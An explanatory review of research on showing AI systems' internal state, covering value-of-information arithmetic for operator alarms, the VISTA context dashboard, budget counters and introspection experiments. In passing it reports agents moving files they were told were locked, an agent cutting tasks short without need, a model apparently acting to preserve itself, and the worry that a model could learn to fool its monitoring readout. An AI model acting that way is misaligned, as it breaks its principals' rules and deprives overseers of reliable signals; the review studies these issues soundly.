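# Effects of displaying AI systems' internal state on the decisions of agents and operators

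## What is displayed, who reads it, and how to tell whether it helps

The internal state of an AI system is any fact about the system's condition that its ordinary output does not show, such as how full its working memory is, what it has spent so far, how likely its answer is to be wrong, or what its network computed while producing a reply. A display presents such a fact to a reader through a screen, a lamp, an alarm or a few lines of text. Engineers add displays because they expect them to help readers make better decisions. Finding out whether they do takes an experiment, or at least some arithmetic.

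The reader may be an operator, a person who supervises the system and can stop, correct or overrule it, or the AI system itself. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a spreadsheet editor. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and enforces its limits. Since the model acts on the text in its prompt, the harness can show an agent its own state by writing that state into the prompt.

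A display can inform a person only if they look at it and know what the reading means. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes how air traffic controllers follow the system's conflict alerts, loosely monitor for anomalies such as an unexpected weather warning, and compare both with physical artifacts like flight strips. They can do this because they have trained at length in what the signals mean and how the system might fail. An agent always receives its readout because it is part of the prompt, but the text may still have no effect on what the agent does next.

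### Kinds of internal state

The simplest kind of display shows the harness's own records. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, built a display that gives an agent the size of each block of text in its window, how recent the block is, whether the agent has archived it, and how much room remains. The harness already has this information, but they argue that the model cannot reliably work it out from the prompt. Robotics has an older example. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), robots' control systems already adjust to battery level, actuator temperature and mechanical load, but these readings are rarely used in the robot's higher-level choice of goals.

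If a system displays "85%" confidence in its answer without explanation, the figure could refer to any of several kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes uncertainty about the data (a missing or conflicting sensor), about how the algorithm has classified the data, about its projection of what comes next, and about whether the chosen action will work.

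Displays can also show what the system writes as it works. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) lists "visible thoughts, plans, and actions" among the design patterns of agent products, and some of those products let the user edit the plan before the agent starts. Such text is easy to read, but it may not match the computation that produced it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind on the search for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state."

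Interpretability researchers look for those discrepancies in the activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. Anyone who has the model can read these numbers, but "we just don't know what any of it means," the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin. One tool for interpreting them is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the activations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains probes with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher gives it many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those three numbers define a direction in space. The further the activations for a new text lie along that direction, the more confidently the probe classifies the text as being about cats. A probe built the same way for deception might serve as a warning light.

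### From a reading to an outcome

A display helps only if several conditions all hold. The reading has to track the fact it stands for, and the reader has to notice it and believe it. A relevant action has to be available, the reader has to act better than they would have without the display, and the better action has to improve the outcome. The display is useless if the reader overlooks a correct reading, and it does harm if the reader believes a wrong one and acts on it.

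Validity also depends on what an observation is taken to mean, because a correct observation can still support a wrong conclusion. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda described a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself, but his team found on closer study that it was "just really confused". Important information is also hard to notice when there is too much to read. Axios reported that after OpenAI's agents carried out a hack in 2026, the outside investigators had so much evidence that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable".

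Trust is how far people say they believe a system, and reliance is how far their actions follow its output. The two can differ. In the 2024 talk *AI Dashboard Design*, Viégas reported that a first user study of a chatbot dashboard had found a significant effect on people's attitudes. This is a result about trust, and it doesn't show whether the dashboard changed their decisions. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations raised trust, at the risk of too much reliance, even when they told the reader nothing new.

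In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when their own judgment differs from it. They leave out cases of agreement, which don't show whether the person relied on the AI. They object to the usual definition of overreliance, which is following a system's output when it is wrong. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, the operator alone is right in 70, and nothing distinguishes one case from another. The operator should follow the aid every time, but would then "overrely" in ten cases through no fault of judgment. They therefore distinguish between the loss from following the aid too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A display of internal state should mainly reduce the second loss, because it can show the operator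 which answers to doubt.

Readers of a display also need a way to act on what it shows. An agent that can see its context window filling up gains little unless it can also move something out. Xu and colleagues pair their display with a tool for archiving text and retrieving it.

Designers can also choose how much of the decision to leave to the reader. A status display gives the system's condition ("ice on the tail") and leaves the action open, while a command display gives the action ("reduce pitch"). Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two with 27 pilots in simulated icing. With either display, pilots did better than with no aid when the information was accurate and worse when it was inaccurate. Wrong commands hurt performance more than wrong status reports, so Sarter and Schroeder preferred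 status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Telling people the right choice can make their later decisions worse. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. At critical moments, a chess program revealed the best move in some games and only flagged the moment as important in others. Revealing the move improved that move, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. The flag improved later moves too, and for expert players it gave over 70% of the benefit of the revealed move. This is the researchers' own summary, and the signals concerned the position on the board, not the program's internal state. The result is still a good reason to measure outcomes well past the decision a display is meant to inform, as the randomized trials of hospital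 monitors do with patients.

### What a reading is worth

Decision theory puts a number on the part of the chain that runs from the reading to the choice of action. The value of information is the expected utility of the best action chosen after the reading, minus that of the best action chosen without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this to explanations of AI models, and it fits any display. Write $s$ for the true state of affairs, $a$ for an action, $u(a,s)$ for the utility of that action in that state, and $v$ for the reading. Then

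$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}_v\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

The left-hand term is an average over readings, where the reader sees each reading and picks the best action for it. In the right-hand term, the reader knows only how common each state is and must pick one action for every case. The difference is zero when no reading would change the best action. It is never negative, because an ideal reader can always ignore the display. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) notes that the framework applies to AI agents as well as people.

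In a hypothetical example, an operator can stop or continue each run of an agent. Letting a bad run continue gives a loss of 100, stopping a good one gives a loss of 20, and the right choice gives no loss. An alarm sounds on 80% of bad runs and 10% of good ones.

Suppose 10% of runs are bad. Without the alarm, the best policy is to let every run continue, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 per run. If the operator stops a run whenever the alarm sounds, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 from bad runs the alarm misses, plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 from good runs the operator stops. The total is 3.8, so the alarm reduces the expected loss by 6.2 per run.

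Now suppose only 1% of runs are bad and the alarm is the same. Letting every run continue gives an expected loss of 1. Stopping every run that sets off the alarm gives about 2.2, with 0.2 from missed bad runs and 1.98 from stopped good ones. Out of 1,000 runs, the alarm goes off for 8 of the 10 bad ones and 99 of the 990 good ones, so a run that sets it off has only about a 7.5% chance of being bad. With these losses, stopping a run is worthwhile only if that chance is above one in six. The best policy is therefore to ignore the alarm, so the alarm has no value here, and an operator who obeys it more than doubles the expected loss.

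| Share of runs that are bad | Cost of continuing all | Cost of stopping all | Cost of obeying the alarm | Value of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 19.8 | 2.18 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

The alarm is worthless again when half the runs are bad, because even a run with no alarm is then too risky to continue. With these costs, it has some value only when between about 2.4% and 47% of runs are bad. A better detector widens the range. If 1% of runs are bad, obeying a detector that gives false alarms on 1% of good runs instead of 10% would reduce the cost from 1 to about 0.4. Deciding whether to install a detector therefore requires knowing the costs and the share of bad runs, as well as the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate. A real operator may know neither the costs nor the share of bad runs. *Information Systems in Management Science*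 says more generally that the definition is straightforward, but applying it to real situations is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

The formula also assumes a perfect reader. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish this theoretical value from the behavioral value, which is the measured difference between how well people decide with and without the display. Behavioral value can be negative, as it is for the operator who obeys the alarm when bad runs are rare.

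It can also fall well short of what the display offers. In one of their tests, the reader had to judge whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, using features from a sparse autoencoder (a method for splitting activations into more readable components). A language model simulated the human reader. An ideal reader would have gained no further information after the first three features. The simulated reader's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, well below what the information in the features allowed.

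They also prove that an explanation computed entirely from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. It can help real people only because they do not extract everything from the input and the prediction themselves. A token count does add new information if the agent has no way to work it out.

People may improve after a display is added for reasons other than its content. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. A sham display is therefore a better control than no display, which would have made the whole gain look like an effect of the explanation.

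### The argument from instruments

Much of the case for displaying an AI system's internal state rests on analogies to other machines. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) began with gas gauges and oven thermometers and argued that if a coffeemaker needs instruments, so does a network with 100 billion parameters. They proposed a live display of how the network represents the user (such as their age or gender) and itself (such as whether it is writing fiction or fact). They called the argument "tentative and untested" and had run no user studies. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) added the history of aviation, where the altimeter and the artificial horizon greatly increased safety.

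The strongest version of the argument for displaying internal state compares AI systems to reactors and airliners. No one runs a reactor or flies an airliner through cloud without gauges, however well the machine has behaved so far. A chatbot's user has only the conversation to go on, and there may be facts about the system's state that it cannot or will not report. The readout doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Viégas and Wattenberg describe the screen in a Tesla, on which nearby cars sometimes flicker and jump between lanes. These errors remind the driver that the car's view of the road can be wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes for something like a precise MRI scan of a model.

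The main weakness of the comparison with gauges is that most readings of a model's activations lack both a theory linking them to behavior and a set limit for action. A pressure gauge has both, because physics connects the pressure in a vessel to what the vessel will do next, and engineers have set a limit above which the operator must act. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that such a theory will arrive for AI, since a model consists of countless weak, nonlinear connections and its behavior may not reduce to a few readable parts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews work that borrows from nuclear regulation, lists AI's "black box" nature and possibly ambiguous safety goals among its differences from nuclear technology.

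Viégas and Wattenberg note that researchers can change some of these internal representations and watch the output change as predicted, which is stronger evidence than correlation that the readings are connected to behavior. This partly makes up for the lack of physics like that behind a boiler's gauges. But a speedometer goes with a speed limit, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet decided what the limits for a chatbot would be. They also warn that a model, unlike a boiler, might learn to fool the readout. For that reason they see some safety in people having information about the system that the system lacks, and they even raise the possibility of a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. Letting an agent read its own gauges gives up that advantage, at least for the information the gauges show.

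Known physics and set limits don't guarantee that a display will help, either. The operators at Three Mile Island had a control room full of instruments during the 1979 accident. But this weakness affects some kinds of internal state less than others. The space left in an agent's context window, for example, has a clear meaning and a hard limit. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, the agent sees the same token estimates that the harness uses to enforce that limit.

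## AI agents shown the state of their own working memory

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must include everything the agent needs in each prompt. The simplest harness appends every action and result to a transcript and sends the whole transcript each time, so long tasks quickly fill the context window. Researchers call this design ReAct. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark built to study the problem, the agent starts with a task description and little knowledge of its environment, and must find out everything else through tool calls. The results can range from a single number to an entire exported inbox. The benchmark keeps each task the same but enlarges the environment, to isolate the effect of the extra text on performance.

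When an agent's transcript outgrows the context window, the harness has to remove or shorten some of it. It can cut the oldest text, hide old tool results or replace them with a summary, but it can't predict which details the task will need later. The agent can judge this better, though it lacks the harness's records of how the context window is being used.

To test how well models judge size, Xu and colleagues took the transcripts of 29 LOCA-Bench runs at the moment when the agent first chose to archive something, removed all information about token counts, and asked four models to estimate the sizes. The median error for the whole transcript ranged from 43% to 84% across models, and the estimates were essentially uncorrelated with the actual sizes. The models were better at comparing sizes. Given two blocks whose sizes were within a factor of two of each other, they picked the larger one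 67% to 75% of the time. Adding the dashboard to the prompt reduced the error for the whole transcript to zero, because the dashboard contained the answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still picked the wrong block in 17% of comparisons even though both sizes were in view.

### How VISTA works

Xu and colleagues built VISTA (Visible Internal State for Tool Agents), a harness layer that works with an unmodified model.

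VISTA divides the transcript into blocks, such as messages or tool results, and gives each one an ID. After every tool result, it writes a new dashboard into the prompt. A bar at the top shows the remaining token budget, which some other systems show to agents on its own as a counter. Below the bar, each block has a row with its approximate size in tokens, age in turns, type and status (such as visible or archived). The dashboard is a status display because it adds no information about the task and doesn't recommend a block to remove. A separate instruction in the prompt explains when to manage the context.

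The agent can respond with two extra tools, one that archives a block and one that permanently deletes it. To archive a block, the agent gives the block's ID and writes a short summary. The harness then moves the exact text to a file outside the window and leaves the summary and the file's path in its place. The agent can later open the file like any other and read all of it or just a few lines.

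If the next prompt would exceed the budget, the harness disables all the ordinary tools until the agent has archived or deleted enough for the prompt to fit. The agent chooses what to remove, but near the limit the harness also moves raw tool results out of the window itself or rejects a new result that is too big.

In one run, the agent had to sort through many emails. The dashboard showed that an inbox export was the biggest block in its context window. The agent archived the export and later read the exact text back for the final step. A harness that had summarized or cleared the export could not have restored the exact values.

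### The value of knowing the sizes

Xu and colleagues prove two results about why an agent needs both the archive and the dashboard. The first is that an agent that cannot retrieve text, and whose window holds only a tenth of the evidence, can reproduce a randomly chosen long passage at most about a tenth of the time. An archive removes this limit, as long as the file paths and the recovered passage fit in the window.

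Theorem 1, the result about the dashboard, concerns an agent that already has a perfect archive and must decide what to put in it. Suppose the window holds $n$ blocks and is over budget. One bulky block is exactly as large as the excess, and the agent will never need it again. Every other block is $1/k$ as large, and the agent will need all of them later. Archiving the bulky block brings the window within budget at once. Otherwise, the agent has to archive $k$ small blocks to free the same space and later fetch each of them back. After each step, the agent learns only whether the window is still too full.

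Let $I$ be the information, in bits, that the agent starts with about which block is the bulky one. Zero bits means that it has no idea, and one bit is enough to halve the list of candidates. If $Z$ is the number of blocks it archives needlessly, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \ge k\left[1-\frac{I+1}{v}\right]_+ \qquad \text{where } v=\log_2\frac{n-k}{k}$$

The small plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero, and the theorem requires $k$ to be at least 2 and less than half of $n$. The proof uses the first $k$ blocks that the agent would archive. If the bulky block isn't among them, archiving all $k$ was needless, so the expected waste is at least $k$ times the probability that this happens. The probability that the bulky block is among them is at most $(I+1)/v$ by Fano's inequality, a standard result about how well anyone can guess from limited information.

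With 64 blocks and a size ratio of 4, $v$ is log₂ 15, or about 3.9. An agent with no information archives at least 3.0 needed blocks on average. With two bits of information, the minimum is 0.9. A full list of sizes gives the agent six bits, enough to pick out one block in 64, so it archives no needed blocks.

These figures are minimums, and the actual values can be much higher. The table's last column gives the exact average for an agent that knows which group contains the bulky block and tries that group's blocks in random order.

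| What the agent knows | Bits | Theorem's minimum | Average with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| The bulky block is one of 16 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| It is one of 8 | 3 | 0 | 2.8 |
| It is one of 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Exactly which block it is | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A hint that rules out three quarters of the blocks hardly helps this agent. Most of the benefit comes from the last few bits, which favors showing exact sizes. Xu and colleagues also prove that a vague sense of size gives the agent only a limited amount of information, however many blocks there are. If the agent misjudges each block's size independently, typically by a factor of about 2.7, and the size ratio is 4, it gets at most about 2.8 bits. With 1,000 blocks in the window, it then wastes at least 2.1 blocks.

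The theorem assumes that the largest block is the useless one. In a real task, the largest block may contain the one figure the final answer depends on, and the agent can't tell this from a list of sizes. The archive limits the damage because the agent can recover from a bad choice by reading the file.

### What changed when researchers removed the dashboard

The main test used Gemini 3 Flash, with a 128,000-token context window, on all 75 LOCA-Bench tasks. The agent solved 38 tasks with the dashboard and 28 in an ablation that removed only the dashboard and left the agent its archive.

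The agent's behavior changed more than its success rate. Over the 75 tasks, it archived text 69 times and retrieved archived text 105 times with the dashboard, compared with 255 and 57 times without it. Archiving often and retrieving little of that text is roughly what the theorem would predict for an agent that cannot see sizes. The agent also used more tokens without the dashboard, 5.25 million per task compared with 2.86 million.

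Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on two other benchmarks. They used 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent searches a fixed collection of documents, and 165 from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The table gives the percentage of questions each system solved. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, has its own method of managing context.

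| System | LOCA-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 22.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 |
| Fixed archiving rule with recovery | 44.0 | 45.3 | 63.6 |
| Claude Code | 42.7 | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| VISTA without the dashboard | 37.3 | 50.0 | 68.5 |
| VISTA without recovery | 45.3 | 43.3 | 72.1 |
| VISTA | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.3 |

On LOCA-Bench, a fixed rule that archived text automatically, without a dashboard, solved 44.0% of tasks. The agent that had the tools but no dashboard solved 37.3%. On this benchmark, giving an agent control over its memory without showing it the state of that memory was therefore worse than giving it no control. On BrowseComp-Plus and GAIA, however, the agent without a dashboard beat the fixed rule by about 5 points. LOCA-Bench puts the most text through the context window, so it gives an agent that can't see the state of its memory the most opportunities to archive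 the wrong thing.

VISTA helps little when the context window has plenty of space. When LOCA-Bench generated only about 8,000 tokens of context, VISTA solved 86.7% of tasks and ReAct 84.0%, a difference of two tasks out of 75. At 128,000 tokens the figures were 50.7% and 22.7%, and at 256,000 they were 32.0% and 12.0%. The dashboard accounts for only part of this gap, because the comparison is between the whole VISTA system and a harness with no memory management. On the other two benchmarks, Xu and colleagues created the shortage of space themselves by limiting the model to 12,000 tokens at a time. With larger windows on BrowseComp-Plus, the methods' results were much closer. With very small windows, the dashboard used up space that the agent needed, even though it took at most about 340 tokens in the runs they measured.

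The ablation is better evidence that the dashboard changed the agent's decisions than that it improved outcomes by any particular amount. The agent solved only ten more of the 75 tasks with the dashboard, and most of the results come from a single run per task. If the two conditions were independent samples, the 95% interval for the 13-point difference would run from about −2 to 29 points. The comparison with Claude Code is also weak evidence. VISTA alone solved 13 tasks and Claude Code alone solved 7, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in four. The stronger evidence is that removing the dashboard lowered the score on all three benchmarks, and that the number of archives on LOCA-Bench nearly quadrupled.

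Xu and colleagues also designed VISTA, chose most of the settings and reimplemented several of the competing methods, which could have biased the results in VISTA's favor. However, other researchers created LOCA-Bench and its scoring, and the ablation is less exposed to this risk than the comparisons with rival systems because Xu and colleagues built both of the versions it compares. They counted timeouts as failures, and 20 of VISTA's 37 failures on LOCA-Bench were timeouts, so a longer time limit might have raised its score.

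A dashboard with scrambled numbers would have been a useful control, as random highlighting was in the hotel review experiment. Xu and colleagues tried different wording and a different layout, and the score stayed within a point or two. Both versions displayed true information, so they don't rule out that any regular reminder to tidy up would have helped. But the agent archived far more without the dashboard, whereas an agent that only needed reminding should have archived less.

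The agent archived something in only 29 of the 75 runs. These included 16 runs in which VISTA solved a task that other methods failed. The agent later read the archived text back in eight of those 16 runs, and in the other eight, archiving mainly cleared space.

The benefit also depended on the model. All four models that Xu and colleagues tried did better on LOCA-Bench with VISTA, but GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained least. On BrowseComp-Plus, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 13.3% without VISTA, 20.0% with it, and 31.3% after training to use it. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on context tools, its ability to judge its own context without a dashboard improved along with its score, which suggests that training can slowly teach a model some of what a dashboard would show it.

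### A correct state table that did not make agents safe

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested whether agents act on correct information about a changing state, using a small file system with three log files and a report. Each file is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive folder without touching a locked file, and leave the report locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on one file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work out the current state from the history.

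The experiment used 400 decision points for each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and varied what came immediately before the command. In one version, the model wrote the command straight away. In another, it wrote out its reasoning first. In a third, a correct table of every file's location and whether it was locked replaced the reasoning. A fourth version used a row of dots as long as the model's reasoning, to test whether extra text alone would help. The results table shows how many attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

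| Before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Correct state table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The state table lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule, but it also led the models to make far more attempts. With the table, Qwen3-8B's lock checks fell from 155 to 18, while its move commands rose from 79 to 148. Checking less is sensible when a correct table is in view, but the model often moved files that the table listed as locked. Total violations rose from 21 to 32 for Qwen3-8B and barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B.

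The table also increased Qwen3-8B's attempts on unlocked files from 22 to 69. That is 47 more permitted attempts, compared with 11 more forbidden ones. The table is a net benefit only if a forbidden attempt does less than about four times as much harm as a permitted attempt does good.

With the table in the prompt, the models answered almost perfectly when asked directly whether a file was locked, but they failed to connect that fact to the rule. In full runs without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files involved a file that the history explicitly listed as locked and that had not been switched since.

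Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the model reasoning it had written for a nearly identical history, in which one file was unlocked instead of locked. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, but never did so with the correct reasoning. When they changed only the explicit statements about the lock, the decision to move the file changed in one case. The models seem to have acted on the plan at the end of the reasoning more than on the facts in it.

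In a related test, the models acted without fresh reasoning but could see some of their earlier notes. For Qwen3.5-9B, sentences that stated only that a file was locked reduced violations from 39 to 24 in 400 decisions, while sentences that combined the lock with an action reduced them to 8. Qwen3-8B showed a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be clear. Pilots in the icing simulator were safer with status displays than with command displays when the aid could be wrong, but a model that isn't reasoning may benefit little from a status report alone.

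A readout left in the prompt after the facts change can also be worse than none. When a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked and a later event locked it, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the prompt contained no notes. VISTA avoids outdated readouts by regenerating its dashboard after every tool result.

The two papers' findings are compatible. Mouseli and Moayedi supplied the table only with reasoning switched off, so *Computation, Not Memory* doesn't show how a model would do with both. Xu and colleagues let their models reason with the dashboard in view. The models in *Computation, Not Memory* are also small, and its table describes files in the environment, not the agent's own condition. VISTA's harness makes the dashboard hard to ignore, because an agent that lets its context window overflow loses its other tools until it frees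 some space. *Computation, Not Memory* had nothing similar to make its models consult the table.

### Uncertainty drawn as a chart

The dashboard and the state table were both text. Agents that can process images could also read a gauge or a chart, but they may read it accurately and still choose badly. *How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?* (Loza and Monadjemi, 2026) showed four models the chance of winning a lottery as a pie chart, a bar chart, an array of icons, a circle or a triangle. The average error ranged from 8 percentage points for GPT-4o to 20 for Granite 3.2 Vision. The models read pie and bar charts most accurately.

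GPT-4o then decided whether to bet. The prize was always $100, and tickets cost from $10 to $100. With an 80% chance of winning and a $60 ticket, for example, the expected profit is $20, so the agent should bet. GPT-4o made the choice with the better expected return 80% of the time. It refused 26% of good bets and accepted 16% of bad ones.

The agent made its best decisions with circles, icon arrays and plain text. With pie and bar charts, which the models had read most accurately, it made worse decisions when the expected profit was high. Loza and Monadjemi don't identify the cause. Their decision test covers one model and simple lotteries, and the charts showed the odds of a game, not the agent's own confidence. The practical lesson for designers is to test how a display affects the agent's choices as well as how accurately the agent reads it. Text is the safer format for now, since the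 agent switched more sharply from refusing to betting at the right point when the odds were in words.

### What models can report without a display

A model cannot reliably detect its own token count, but it might have some access to its confidence or to what it is currently representing.

The Delegate Game, described in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, tests whether a model can access its own confidence by looking at its choices instead of trusting its claims about itself. The model first answers a set of hard questions. It later sees the questions again and can either answer each one or pass it to a teammate, whose ability it has seen in an earlier round. If the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong, it should pass those questions to the teammate, and the team's score should be higher than the model's own.

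By choosing which questions to pass on, 8 of 11 models improved the score by more than chance on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only 2 did so on factual questions with short answers. Part of the problem was that some models passed on too many questions and others too few. A measure that ignores how many questions a model passed on, and looks only at which ones, gives a correlation of at most 0.32 between its choice and whether it had known the answer, where 1 would be perfect. Even this figure may overstate the ability, because a model can guess from a question's length that it is hard. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) controls for several such cues and still finds that most models' choices follow their earlier uncertainty, but describes the ability as limited and dependent on context. An accurate confidence display could therefore give these models a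 good deal of information about their uncertainty that they can't detect on their own.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for a more direct kind of self-knowledge. They recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which gave a direction much like the one a probe uses. They then added that direction to the model's activations during a conversation, told the model they might be injecting a thought, and asked if it noticed one. They could check the answer because they knew which concept they had added.

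Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 each noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and network layer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* emphasizes that they did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to notice one. When the researchers asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed.

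An alarm this insensitive would rarely be worth having. If 1% of runs are bad and the costs are the same as in the earlier alarm example, an alarm that catches a fifth of the bad runs is worth having only if it goes off on fewer than about 1% of good runs. A hundred trials without a false alarm are too few to show that the rate is this low, because the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Researchers disagree about whether the models were introspecting at all. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that naming an injected concept is less impressive than detecting the injection. If a researcher pushes a model's activations towards "bread", it is no surprise that the model writes "bread". To report the injection, the model has to detect that its state doesn't fit the context.

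*Introspection or entropy?* offers a simpler explanation even for that. An injection might disturb the model and make it less sure of any answer, so that a confident "no" moves towards "yes". Anthropic's researchers had checked for this by injecting concepts before unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and they found no increase in "yes" answers. But a model that is very sure the Earth isn't flat can become much less sure and still answer "no" when asked if it is. *Introspection or entropy?* therefore measures the underlying scores for "yes" and "no" in 14 open-weight models. On average, injection raised the score for "yes" by about as much on factual questions as on the question about injected thoughts. In another test, the models were asked about one concept while a different one was injected, and they were no less likely to say yes than when the two matched.

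These are averages, however, and the effect was much stronger for the question about injected thoughts in some models and for the factual questions in others. None of the 14 was a Claude model, so the result doesn't directly overturn Anthropic's. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) finds that injection at some layers makes a model more likely to say "yes" in general, while injection at others specifically affects its answer to the question about its state. It concludes that models do detect injections but make up what was injected, with "apple" the most common wrong guess.

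*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could detect concepts injected into the earlier part of a conversation. By default, the model reported an injection only 0.3% of the time, although its middle layers contained a clear signal that faded before the output. When the model was first given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected carried 1.05 bits of information, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification of nine equally common concepts, so they reflected some information about the content, but not much.

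The size of that increase is a problem for using self-reports in place of a display. Depending on what else is in the prompt, the same model with the same injected concept can deny noticing it almost every time or report it two times in five. A token count from the harness doesn't vary in this way.

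## AI agents shown a running count of their budget

An agent's budget is how much of a resource, such as tokens, web searches or money, it may use on a task. The harness keeps the count and usually ends the run when the budget runs out. An agent with a full context window can archive text to make room, as agents did with VISTA, but it can't recover tokens it has already spent. A running count can therefore inform only the agent's decisions about how to use what is left and when to stop.

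Reports differ on the effects of showing agents a running count of their budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) that showing agents a count of tool calls made them more accurate. In Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, showing agents a count of tokens had no effect. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a model that tracked its context window and cut tasks short when it judged the window nearly full, though plenty of room remained.

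### A count of calls, with instructions

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested agents that answer questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent had separate budgets for searches and pages. After every tool result, a module called Budget Tracker added a line to the prompt such as "Query Budget Used: 8, Query Budget Remaining: 92", with the same two figures for pages. The prompt began with instructions for each budget level.

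| Budget left | Searches at each step | Pages at each step | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 precise queries | 1 or 2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 search or page in total, only if essential | (same) | Answer, or admit there is no answer |

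The prompt also included an instruction to justify the choice of tools by the remaining budget. The count alone is a status display, but these instructions make it work much like a command display, because the agent can look up what to do at each reading.

The main test used three sets of questions that are hard to answer without persistent searching: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and HLE-Search. Each tool had a budget of 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the tracker, averaged over three runs.

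| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

The gains are small, between 1.0 and 2.6 points, and several are not much larger than the variation between runs, but all nine results are positive.

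In the best-known result, Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well on BrowseComp with the tracker and 10 calls per tool as it did with 100 calls and no tracker, at 31.3% lower cost.

| Agent | Budget per tool | Correct | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
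| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

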